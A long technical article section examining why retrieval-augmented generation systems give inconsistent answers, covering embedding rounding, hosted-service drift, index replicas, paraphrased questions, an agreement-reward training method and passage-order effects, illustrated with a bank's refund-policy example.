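Wang and Tallent measured ε for BGE, a common open embedding model, by embedding the same texts in float32 and in three lower-precision formats. One of these, TF32, is a GPU mode that multiplies float32 numbers at reduced precision.

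| Format | Distance from float32 (ε) | Gaps at risk if only the question changes (2ε) | Gaps at risk if the passages change too (4ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 0.000409 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |
| float16 | 0.000574 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |
| bfloat16 | 0.00631 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The third column applies if the bank embeds questions in the lower-precision format but keeps its float32 index. If it also re-embeds the passages in that format, each passage can move by up to ε, which doubles the limit.

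In the bank's example, passage 3 leads passage 4 by 0.01. By the 2ε limit, float16 can't reverse that lead but bfloat16 could, which would drop the exception for Premier accounts from the prompt. However, the limit assumes that the two passages point in opposite directions, and passages about refunds in one document are probably fairly similar. If the cosine between them is 0.5, they are a distance of 1 apart, and bfloat16 can shift the gap by at most 0.0063, which is too little to swap them. To shift it even that much, the drift would have to point almost exactly along the line between the two passages. BGE's embeddings have 768 numbers, and a random drift in that many dimensions typically shifts the gap by about a twenty-eighth of the limit.

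The measured distances are also not maximums, so another text could drift further. The table is still a useful estimate of when retrieval might become inconsistent. A bank can log the gap between its last included passage and its first excluded one, and check how often it is under 0.001.

When the format stayed the same, all three models that Wang and Tallent tested produced bit-identical embeddings in five runs. PyTorch's settings for deterministic computation had no effect on the embeddings, and turning them off made the models 10–15% faster. But every run embedded the same texts, whereas a busy embedding server would batch a customer's question with other questions, which could change the rounding.

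### Embeddings from a hosted service

Many companies buy embeddings from a provider, and most of the evidence on these services comes from their users. In *the same text but return the different vectors*, a Voyage AI customer reports that "hello" produced one embedding when sent alone and another when sent with a second text, which is the pattern batching would cause.

OpenAI's customers report that embedding the same text again produces changes ranging from negligible to very large. In the forum thread *Does Embeddings have temperature?*, a user sent one sentence to text-embedding-3-large ten times, and the lowest cosine similarity between any two results was 0.999997. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the two least similar embeddings were about 0.0024 apart. A shift of that size in a query's embedding could reorder two passages whose distances from the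 query differ by less than about 0.005.

Another thread, *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, describes a much worse case. A developer sent the title "War Stories On The Path To Least Privilege" to text-embedding-3-small twice in a row, and about a quarter of the time the cosine between the two embeddings was only 0.968. That is a distance of 0.25, which makes the limit of 2ε 0.5. The bank's five passages all score between 0.61 and 0.84, so a change of that size could in principle put them in any order.

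A second user replied with an AI-written diagnosis that blamed the way the developer had measured similarity. The developer then normalised the vectors explicitly and got 0.968 again, which ruled that explanation out. Similarity varied much less in the second user's own test, staying within a range of about 0.0001 over 100 calls that compared one question with one paragraph. The developer had found one bad text in a whole dataset, and nobody in the thread identified the cause. Most questions are probably safe, but a bank would not know in advance which ones aren't.

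The bank can store the embedding of every question under a hash of its exact text and reuse it when the same text comes in again. Identical questions then have identical embeddings for as long as the stored copy lasts, but the copy isn't reused if a customer adds even a comma.

Providers can also change the model behind the service. *The Commercial Tax* (2026), a benchmark study, reran hosted embedding models. Three reproduced their scores to two decimal places, and text-embedding-3-large deviated the most. According to the paper, hosted services are not pinned to a version, so some drift is expected.

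### Databases in use

A database that serves many customers keeps several copies, or replicas, of its data. If each replica builds its own HNSW graph, replicas that hold the same passages can return different ones for the same query. In *Getting different results for KNN query on replication nodes*, a user of the search engine Manticore describes inserting rows in several rounds of about a thousand. All the rows reached every replica, but the same query gave different results depending on which replica handled it. After the user deleted everything and imported the data in one go, every replica returned the same results.

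Replicas may also explain an observation in *Should The Same FAISS k-NN Query Yield The Same Results Each Time?*, a thread on the forum of the search engine OpenSearch. The same HNSW query gave different results although the index had not changed. The differences disappeared when the user set the search to collect many more candidates than it returned. This is consistent with replicas being the cause, because larger searches of two different graphs are more likely to find the same true neighbours. The user was also filtering the results, which could have contributed.

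Collecting extra candidates also helps with ties. If two of the bank's documents contain the same sentence, their passages have identical embeddings and scores. When a tie falls at the cutoff, which passage is retrieved can depend on storage order or on which thread finished first. Sorting by score and then by a permanent passage number makes the choice consistent, but only if the search has collected both passages.

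The safest remedy for replicas is to copy the index rather than have each replica build its own. *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026) explains that PostgreSQL does this automatically for indexes built into the database. It records every change to the index's pages in a log, and the replicas replay the log. Some faster designs keep the index outside the database's pages, so their changes never reach the log and they need their own replication method.

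Writing to an index while customers search it can do more harm than any of this. *SVFusion* (2026) reports a stress test in which half the requests inserted embeddings and the other half searched for them. Without coordination between inserts and searches, the share of correct searches fell from 96% at 500 requests per second to 18% at 10,000, because searches read half-updated parts of the graph. Coordination kept the share at 96%, but at the highest load it raised the 99th-percentile response time from 7.4 to 33.2 milliseconds.

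A bank's policies change a few times a month at most, so it can build one index overnight, copy it to every server and switch them all at once. If the servers use the same question embedding and a fixed rule for ties, they all return the same list of passages until the next switch. The only drawback is that new documents have to wait for that switch before they can be retrieved.

### New documents and new embedding models

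Some lists of retrieved passages should change when the bank adds documents. After Wang and Tallent added documents to their indexes, an average of 79.3% of the old top 50 results stayed in the top 50 with HNSW, 80.6% with IVF and 80.4% with the method based on random projections.

Exact search would produce almost the same figures. The collection had grown from 7,920 documents to 9,900, so the old documents made up 80% of it. If the new documents are as relevant as the old ones on average, old documents should fill about 80% of the new top 50. These must all come from the old top 50, because adding documents doesn't change how the old ones rank against each other. About 80% of the old list should therefore survive. Wang and Tallent did not run exact search in this test, but nothing in the result suggests that the approximate searches failed.

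Chance also accounts for the differences between questions. With HNSW, the surviving share ranged from 64% to 92%, which Wang and Tallent take as a sign that some questions are more sensitive to new data than others. If each of the 50 places has an 80% chance of keeping its passage, the share has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and chance alone should produce extremes near 66% and 94% among 100 questions.

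By this rough estimate, if the bank adds 1% more passages that are as relevant as the existing ones, each place in a top-five list has about a 99% chance of staying the same, and about 5% of questions get a changed list. Real updates affect some topics more than others. A new fee schedule will hardly affect questions about mortgages but will change most lists for questions about fees, as the bank intends.

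Changing the embedding model alters the results much more. Wang and Tallent compared three models on 5,000 documents, using exact search and float32 so that only the model varied. BGE and E5, both built for retrieval, shared 54% of their top 50 results. A small Qwen model shared 45% with BGE and 43% with E5. Two random lists would share about 1%, so the models agreed substantially, but they ranked the shared documents quite differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.32 to 0.38. Judging by its name, the Qwen model is a general language model rather than one trained to produce embeddings, which may explain its lower agreement.

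A bank that changes embedding models must embed all its passages again, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. It should treat the result as a new retriever. If it rents the model, the provider may decide when the model changes.

### When does a different passage change the answer?

Even with greedy decoding on a deterministic server, the text of the answer may change if any passage changes, because every logit depends on the whole prompt. Whether the information changes depends first on which passage is dropped. If passage 4 (payment within five working days) replaces passage 2 (how to claim), the deadline in the answer should stay the same. If it replaces passage 3, the prompt no longer includes the Premier exception and some customers get a wrong answer.

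*RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) varied the retriever, the generator and the number of passages, and concluded that a generator's robustness to irrelevant text mostly determines how stable a RAG system's accuracy is. Using a different retriever or prompt changed the scores but not this pattern. In the paper's first version (2024), GPT-3.5 and Google's FLAN models improved as they got more passages, then levelled off, usually at ten or more. The Llama models and Claude Haiku did best with fewer than five passages, then got steadily worse. Extra irrelevant passages lowered every model's accuracy, even when the prompt contained the right one.

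This suggests that swapping one irrelevant passage for another can disrupt an easily distracted generator, while a robust one would be affected mainly by losing the evidence. However, Hsia and colleagues measured average accuracy, not whether individual answers changed. The models they tested are also several generations old, and current ones are probably harder to distract.

Retrieving more passages can keep a near-tie at the cutoff from removing something important, because the cutoff then falls among less relevant passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) shows a possible drawback. It reports 56 runs on 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, using exact search, greedy decoding and a small generator, FLAN-T5-base. F1 measures word overlap between the answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Without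 any disturbance, the averages were as follows.

| Passages retrieved | Right paragraph found | F1 | Tokens in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.426 | 470 |

The retriever found the right paragraph more often with every extra passage, but the answers were best with three. Muthyam mainly attributes this to the additional text distracting the generator. Truncation may matter as much, because the set-up cuts prompts off at 512 tokens and puts the question after the passages, so an overlong prompt could lose part of the question. With passages of 140 tokens, F1 was 0.322 for four passages and 0.524 for five, a jump that distraction can't explain. A current model with room for hundreds of thousands of tokens would not truncate these prompts, so the table is weak evidence against retrieving more passages.

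Splitting documents into pieces can lose an answer before any search takes place. When Muthyam split the paragraphs into 80-token pieces and dropped very short leftovers, 23 of the 500 answers were missing from the index. With 140-token pieces, only three were missing.

Muthyam also replaced each retrieved passage with a random one at a set probability. As that probability rose from 10% to 30%, average F1 fell gradually from 0.548 to 0.442. This is a crude approximation of what a bank would see, since a rebuilt index or a rounding error swaps a passage for one that is nearly as close to the question.

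At a 20% replacement rate, Muthyam repeated the test with three seeds, each giving different replacements. The standard deviation of F1 was only about 0.01, although most questions had different passages from run to run. A given place in the list keeps its original passage in two runs only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). With two passages per question, about 59% of questions had different passages in any two runs, and with five, about 89% did. Average F1 barely changed either because gains on some questions offset losses on others or because many answers stayed the same despite the new passages. The published averages can't show which explanation is right, and customers would notice a difference only if individual answers had changed.

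To measure how a growing collection affects answers, *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) keeps the question, the generator and the number of passages fixed, enlarges the collection step by step, and counts how often the meaning of the answer to each question changes. Because answers may differ even when the passages don't, it then subtracts the disagreement between repeated runs on the same version of the collection. If 25% of a bank's answers changed after an update, but 10% also changed between two runs without one, the update would account for about 15 percentage points.

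## What happens when the question is worded differently?

Even if a bank keeps every part of its pipeline unchanged, two customers who ask the same question in different words can get different answers. Suppose a second customer writes, "It's been six weeks since you charged me for paying late. Is a refund still possible?" A member of staff would see that this is the first customer's question, but the pipeline receives a different string.

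The reworded question gets a new embedding, and the word "refund" may bring it closer to passage 4. That could push the Premier exception in passage 3 out of the prompt, since the two passages' scores differ by only a hundredth. Even if the retriever returns the same three passages, the prompt contains a different question, so an opening that was slightly more probable than the alternatives for the first customer may not be the most probable for the second.

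Rewording a question moves its embedding much further than rounding does. Two wordings whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, almost 800 times the drift that Wang and Tallent measured for float16. Rewording is unlikely to reorder passages with very different scores, but it can easily reorder passages whose scores differ by only 0.01.

### How much comes from each stage

In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, the Capital One and University of Maryland researchers measured how much the retriever and the generator each contribute to differences between answers. They took questions from six public datasets: TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which have short factual answers; 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and MuSiQue, which require facts from several documents; and ELI5 and Natural Questions, which call for answers of several sentences. Llama 3.1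 70B wrote five paraphrases of each question. Llama 3.1 8B answered from the top five passages with greedy decoding, so that random token choice would not add to the differences.

The researchers then compared the paraphrases of each question in pairs, in three ways:

- Retriever consistency is the average Jaccard overlap between the two lists of passages.
- End-to-end consistency is the share of pairs whose answers convey the same information, according to a judge model, when each paraphrase retrieves its own passages.
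- Generator consistency is the same share when every paraphrase gets the passages retrieved for the original question.

The last column below divides the disagreement that remains with shared passages by the disagreement with separate ones.

| Dataset | Passage overlap | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages | Disagreement remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 52% |
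| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 75% |
| 2Wiki | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 68% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% | 58% |
| ELI5 | 27.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% | 69% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% | 68% |

Two lists of five passages overlap by 25% if they share two passages and by 43% if they share three. Most paraphrases therefore retrieved at least one new passage, and often two or three. But giving every paraphrase the same passages removed only a quarter to a half of the disagreement. The rest occurred even though the generator had the same evidence each time.

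Some of that remainder may not come from the generator. It includes any disagreement caused by a paraphrase that slightly changes the question, and any mistakes by the judge, which was given only the two answers when it compared short ones. It also includes any disagreement caused by rounding, which can occur even when the same string is run twice.

The retriever's share depends on how far the lists diverge. The researchers sorted the Natural Questions items by overlap.

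| Passage overlap | Share of questions | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 31% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 45% | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 24% | 64.9% | 69.2% |

Shared passages raise agreement by 25.5 points where the retrieved lists have little in common and by 4.3 points where they mostly coincide. The last column barely changes, so a retriever that returned the same passages for every wording would raise agreement on this dataset to about 68%, leaving about a third of pairs in disagreement.

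*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) reports that Atlas, an early retrieval-augmented model, became more consistent across paraphrases, though not perfectly so, when it was given the same relevant text for each one. Its consistency fell when it was given the same irrelevant text for each one.

### Why average accuracy hardly moves

Accuracy was almost the same on the paraphrased questions as on the originals. On HotpotQA, 37.0% of answers to the original questions matched the correct answer exactly, compared with 36.4% for the paraphrases. Across all six datasets, accuracy changed by at most 2.7 points, measured by exact match for short answers and by a judge for long ones.

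As with prefix caching, accuracy can stay the same when answers change, because right answers that turn wrong can be offset by wrong ones that turn right. Accuracy also doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another. On MuSiQue, only about 11% of answers to the paraphrases contained the correct one, so at most 22% of pairs could include a right answer. About 52% of pairs disagreed, so more than half of those disagreements must have been between two wrong answers. Long answers can also differ and both be correct.

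The small changes in accuracy are also hard to distinguish from noise. Nearly all the accuracies for original questions are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per dataset. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

The result also depends on careful paraphrasing, and real customers don't check that their wording still asks for the answer the bank intended. For the short-answer and multi-document datasets, the researchers showed the paraphrasing model the correct answer so that every version would still ask for it. Without the answer, the model turned a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background, and exact matches on HotpotQA fell from 37.0% to 27.4%.

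### Rewarding agreement

Because much of the disagreement comes from the generator, the Capital One and Maryland researchers trained it to give the same answer to paraphrased questions. They adapted group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In ordinary GRPO, the model samples several answers to a question, a formula scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

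Their version, Paraphrased Set GRPO, samples g answers to each of n paraphrases and scores each answer by its similarity to the answers given to the *other* paraphrases:

```
r(i,j) = sum of sim( o(i,j), o(u,m) ) over all u ≠ i and m = 1…g
         ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                              (n − 1) × g
```

Here o(i,j) is the j-th answer to paraphrase i, and sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1. For short answers, the researchers used BLEU-1, the share of one answer's words that also appear in the other, with a penalty for answers that are too short.

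Suppose a customer with a Premier account asks how long they have to reclaim a late fee. The right answer is 60 days, but the model often misses this exception for Premier accounts. If we word the question three ways and sample two answers to each, we might get the following.

| Wording | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 days | 60 days |
| B | 30 days | 30 days |
| C | 30 days | 60 days |

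The first answer to wording A completely matches three of the four answers to B and C and shares one of its two words with the fourth, so its reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. The second answer gets (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.625. GRPO then subtracts the average for wording A, 0.75, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.125. This gives +1 to the first answer, which is wrong, and −1 to the second, which is right, so training pushes the model towards telling every Premier customer that they have 30 days.

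If the correct answers are known, the method can add an accuracy reward:

```
final reward = α × r(i,j) + γ × accuracy
```

The researchers set both weights to 1 and measured accuracy by word overlap with the correct answer (F1). "60 days" then scores 0.625 + 1 = 1.625 and "30 days" scores 0.875 + 0.5 = 1.375, so training favours the right answer. But if all four answers to B and C had been "30 days", both answers to A would have scored 1.5, because the accuracy reward would only have cancelled the advantage of matching the majority.

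Training used six paraphrases of each question and four answers to each paraphrase. Comparing every answer with all 20 answers to the other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question, so each answer was compared with only three of them, which takes 72.

Training on the long-answer datasets left out the accuracy reward, because such questions have no single correct answer. Instead, it added a small penalty for diverging from the original model, to keep the model from settling on bland answers that fit any wording. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B before and after training. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right answer or, for ELI5 and Natural Questions, if a judge accepts it.

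| Dataset | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 → 91.3% | 88.5 → 93.0% | 74 → 83% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 → 73.6% | 71.9 → 88.2% | 42 → 48% |
| 2Wiki | 65.5 → 77.8% | 76.4 → 95.5% | 37 → 40% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 → 72.3% | 69.7 → 92.7% | 12 → 25% |
| ELI5 | 62.8 → 72.7% | 74.2 → 80.8% | 74 → 78% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 → 59.3% | 68.2 → 75.5% | 61 → 59% |

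Training raised agreement on every dataset, by 6 to 24 points when each paraphrase retrieved its own passages. Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning changed agreement on TriviaQA by less than two points. After training, 9–41% of pairs still disagreed, so the method makes different answers less common but doesn't rule them out.

The researchers suggest that rewarding a model for giving the same answer across wordings also improves its accuracy, because it is more likely to repeat a correct answer than an invented one. Their evidence is mixed. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on TriviaQA for agreement alone, its exact matches rose from 42.0% to 51.5%, but the share of answers that contained the correct one rose only from 58% to 59%. Most of the gain in exact matches probably came from shorter answers that gave only the name or date.

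They acknowledge that their method can produce consistent but wrong answers, and argue that these are still better than inconsistent wrong ones. Khatchadourian made a similar case for audits. The argument doesn't apply to the Premier example, where the untrained model was sometimes right and training without an accuracy reward would make it wrong for everyone.

To test whether the model had merely learned safe, generic answers, it was trained on one long-answer dataset and tested on the other. Trained on Natural Questions, it was as accurate on ELI5 as the untrained model (74%), and agreement was 6.7 points higher. Trained on ELI5 and tested on Natural Questions, its agreement rose by 3.6 points and its accuracy fell from 61% to 57%. A wholesale collapse would have been much worse, as ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers shows. On Natural Questions, that method raised the overlap in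 wording from 14.2 to 37.1, while judged agreement fell from 53.2% to 36.2% and accuracy from 61% to 22%. A bank that trained its model with the agreement reward would therefore have to track accuracy separately, since the reward alone can't reveal such a collapse.

In *Harmonizing Diverse Models*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues pursue the same goal by using synthetic training data and merging several models layer by layer.

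### Typos, padding and casual questions

Customers also make spelling mistakes, add irrelevant detail and leave words out. Perçin, Su and colleagues tested such changes in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), using four retrievers and three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to make the questions more formal, padded or vaguer, and a program to insert typos. The table shows the share of relevant documents in the top five on HotpotQA for BGE, an embedding model, and BM25, a keyword method that scores documents by the words they share with the question.

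| Version of the question | BGE | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| More formal | 69.3% | 54.2% |
| Padded with redundant detail | 66.9% | 44.7% |
| Vaguer | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Typos in 10% of words | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Typos in 25% of words | 47.8% | 41.9% |

Padding questions with extra words hurt BM25, the keyword method, much more than BGE, since every extra word can match an irrelevant document. Typos hurt BGE more, although it still found more of the relevant documents than BM25. The "vaguer" row is less worrying than it looks, because the researchers told GPT-4o to make those questions unclear, and a system needn't answer an unclear question the same way as a clear one.

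When Perçin and colleagues gave the generators only the correct documents, the models mostly handled typos in 10% of words, so those typos mainly harm retrieval. For padded, formal and vague questions on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, changes in the final answers correlated more strongly with the generator's sensitivity than with the retriever's. On Natural Questions, the correlation with the retriever's sensitivity was stronger for every type of change to the question. These correlations are weak, at 0.40 or less, but they support the researchers' advice that developers test each stage on their own data.

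Retrieval can make a model more sensitive to wording. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions to be less formal, harder to read, more polite or ungrammatical. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people and things, accuracy fell by 22.5% on average with retrieval and by 10.8% without it, relative to scores on the original questions. With larger models, the gap narrowed for some changes and widened for others.

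These drops seem to conflict with the stable accuracy in the Capital One and Maryland experiments, but the rewordings that caused them were rougher. The most damaging change, translating a question into Afrikaans and back, turned the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey", a misspelling that could easily make retrieval fail.

Human rewording seems to cause even more trouble for systems in which the model decides whether to search. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had 12 people write two new versions of each of 600 questions. In up to 55% of cases, at least one of the new versions reversed the model's decision to retrieve. One customer could therefore get an answer based on the bank's documents while another with the same question gets one from the model's memory. A bank can remove this source of variation by always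 retrieving.

### Putting the question into a standard form

The most direct remedy is to rewrite each question before the search. If N is the rewriting step, the pipeline becomes:

```
standard question = N(customer's question)
passages          = R(standard question)
answer            = G(standard question, passages)
```

If N turns two wordings into exactly the same string and the generator never sees the customer's own words, a deterministic system will give both the same answer. If a pipeline rewrites the question for the search but puts the original in the prompt, the generator's answer can still vary with the wording. In the Capital One and Maryland experiments, the generator caused more of the inconsistency than the search did.

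In practice, rewriting usually aims only to make a question make sense outside its conversation. *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?* (2026) describes systems that do this by replacing pronouns and filling in missing words. This helps the retriever, but a language model that does the rewriting is also sensitive to wording. Suppose nine wordings in ten lead to one standard form, and the rest lead to forms that no other customer gets. Two customers then share a standard question only 81% of the time.

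A model that writes its own searches can add variation even when the wording of the question stays the same. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) at Adobe ran each of 739 questions through such a system ten times, with identical wording. The system found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

Cao and colleagues tested two remedies on PopQA. In the first, called HyDE, a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the retriever searches with that instead of the question. HyDE improved retrieval for most reworded questions by 2.6% on average, but worsened it by 5.4% for the original questions and by 11% for those translated into another language and back. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) reports that rewriting helps most when the input is very unlike a question, as with the statements in a fact-checking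 dataset.

The second remedy, reranking, worked better. A slower model reads the question together with each candidate passage from the retriever and picks the best. Retrieval improved by 16.6% for reworded questions and 7.4% for the originals, and answers improved by 8.5% and 1.8%, respectively. Reranking helps because rewording tends to push the right passage down the list without removing it. With one of the retrievers, typos cut the share of relevant passages found by 22.2% in the top five but by only 12.0% in the top 100. Reworded questions still did worse than the originals after reranking.

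*CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026) rewrites the question several ways, reranks one shared pool of documents for each version, and generates an answer from each ranking. It then measures the model's confidence in every answer under every wording, and picks the answer with the highest average confidence after subtracting a penalty for variation. Exact matches rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA and 9.1 on MuSiQue over the best earlier method that used several queries. Averaging over wordings should also make the answer depend less on the customer's phrasing, but the published gains are in accuracy. Two customers who phrase a question differently would still get different rewrites.

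A bank that wants something closer to a guarantee could write a fixed list of, say, 200 standard questions, have staff check a prepared answer to each, and use a classifier to match each customer's question to the nearest one. Two wordings could still lead to different entries, but staff would have checked both answers. The list would need separate entries for questions whose answers differ, for example between Premier and ordinary customers. Questions it doesn't cover would have to go to a person or back to the ordinary pipeline.

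## Does the order of the passages change the answer?

Two customers can word a question differently and still get the same passages in a different order. The retriever normally sorts passages by their closeness to the question, so one customer's prompt might contain passages 1, 2, 3 and the other's 1, 3, 2. The Jaccard overlap between the two lists is 1, but the prompts differ, so the generator may answer them differently.

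A rebuilt index or a rounding error can also swap two passages with nearly equal scores. In a list of five, four neighbouring pairs can swap without any passage dropping out, and only one pair, the fifth and sixth, can swap across the cutoff. If the bank retrieves four passages instead of three to make sure that the Premier exception in passage 3 reaches the model, passages 3 and 4 will both be in the prompt. But their scores differ by only a hundredth of a point, so their order can still change.

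### Why a transformer depends on order

Current language models are transformers, networks that build a vector (a list of numbers) for each token over many layers. In each layer, attention scores how relevant the other tokens are, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights. Apart from rounding, a sum is the same in any order, so attention on its own would ignore the order of the passages. Two additions to attention make the order matter.

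One reason the order can change the answer is the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Passage 3 gives Premier customers "60 days instead of 30". If passage 1 comes before it, the vectors for passage 3 can include the information that the 30 days are the time limit for reclaiming a late fee. If passage 3 comes first, the model computes its vectors without information from passage 1, and only later tokens can connect the exception to the rule.

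The other is the position encoding, which makes the attention score depend on where the tokens are. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, if two earlier tokens are equally relevant but one is 50 tokens further back, the nearer one gets e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much weight. Rotary encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use, rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on the position, so the score also depends on the distance.

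Passages 1, 2, 3 and passages 1, 3, 2 are therefore different inputs, and every logit can differ, even on a deterministic server. The change has no bound like the 2ε limit on the effect of rounding. Since k passages can be ordered in k! ways, there are 6 possible inputs for three passages, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten.

Some positions also tend to have more influence than others. *Found in the Middle* (2024) measured average attention in a model given about 20 passages and found that the first and last got the most, whatever they contained. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, in which a deep stack of causally masked layers favours the beginning and end of the input even before training. In its experiment, the imbalance grew over the first 100 training steps. However, the proof applies to a simplified model, and trained models differ. *Layer-wise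 Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites studies in which some models favoured the beginning of the input and others strongly favoured the end.

### Lost in the middle, then and now

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration that order matters in *Lost in the Middle*. They asked each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. With each question they supplied 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and they varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when it was at the beginning or end of the list and lowest when it was in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20% from its best position to its worst. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst result was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

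Those models are now more than three years old. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on recent models in four languages, with 500 questions per language. Each prompt had 20 documents, and the one containing the answer was in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for four of their eight models.

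| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did somewhat better with the answer at either end, but for the large ones the gap was only two or three points, or ten to fifteen questions out of 500, and part of that could be chance. When the DeepSeek models reasoned before answering, their accuracy varied even less with the answer's position. Li and colleagues examined the 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and to pick out the most relevant document in 18.

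The improvement since 2023 is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest, because the newer test is easier. Liu and colleagues filled the prompt with the passages without the answer that a retriever ranked most relevant. Li and colleagues chose the other 19 documents at random, and models seldom mistake a random document for the right one.

The effect of position can depend heavily on the surrounding text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt. When the rest of the prompt was 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions, three of the four newest models did about equally well in both places, and the fourth scored 32 points lower in the middle. When the other problems had no solutions, all four scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle, depending on the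 model and the length. The experiment moved the question rather than the evidence, and a model given hundreds of unsolved problems may fail to identify which one to solve. A RAG prompt keeps the question in a fixed place, so the drops don't carry over directly. But they are a reason not to conclude that position has no effect from tests with only one kind of surrounding text.

Models that read both images and text show other patterns. In *Lost at the End* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B received ten retrieved passages for each question about a picture, and its accuracy was 16.5 points higher when the right passage came first than when it came last. In *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025), four models answered questions about charts, and the gap between the best and worst positions widened as the number of retrieved charts grew from three to twenty.

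### What does Stable-RAG's 50.8% count?

All of these tests measure average accuracy at each position, but a bank that wants consistent answers needs to know how often an individual answer changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Stable-RAG*, which is also the name of their method for training a model to depend less on order. They used the top five Wikipedia passages for each question, which made a prompt of under 1,000 tokens, far shorter than those in which models had trouble before. They set the temperature to 0.01, which almost eliminated randomness in the choice of tokens.

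Their main measure is the "perturbation success rate", which is how often reordering the passages produces a wrong answer. For 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, they fixed the passage with the answer in one of the five positions and reordered the others. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Place of the passage with the answer | Perturbation success rate |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 71.4% |
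| Third | 81.9% |
| Fourth | 85.5% |
| Fifth | 84.4% |

The rate measures wrong answers, not changed ones, so the first row does not show that half of all answers change when the other passages move. The paper defines the rate as the proportion of successful reorderings "to produce hallucination results" among the 1,000 questions. It describes no step that removes questions the model gets wrong in every order, and such questions raise the rate at all five positions even if their answers never change.

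The definition also doesn't specify whether the percentage is the share of all reorderings that led to a wrong answer or the share of questions for which at least one reordering did. The paper's other results make the first reading unlikely. The percentage averages 74.8% over the five positions, so on that reading the model would have been right only 25.2% of the time with the answer in its prompt. It scored the same 25.2% on the full test set with no passages, and 45.8% with an ordinary retrieved list, which often lacks the answer.

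If a single wrong answer is enough, the high figures are much less surprising. With one passage fixed, the other four can stand in 24 orders. Suppose that each order independently had a 3% chance of causing a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake in 24 would be

1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 0.52

which is close to the first row. A chance of 8% per order would give 86%, close to the fourth. Real mistakes are not independent, since a hard question goes wrong in many orders. The calculation still shows that a worst-case measure can turn a difference of about five points in ordinary accuracy into a difference of 35.

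If every row of the table used the same 1,000 questions, then for at least 34.7% of them, whether the model answers correctly depends on the order of the passages. This holds on either reading of the percentage. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add the same amount to each row, so the difference of 34.7 points between the first and fourth rows must come from questions whose correctness depends on the order.

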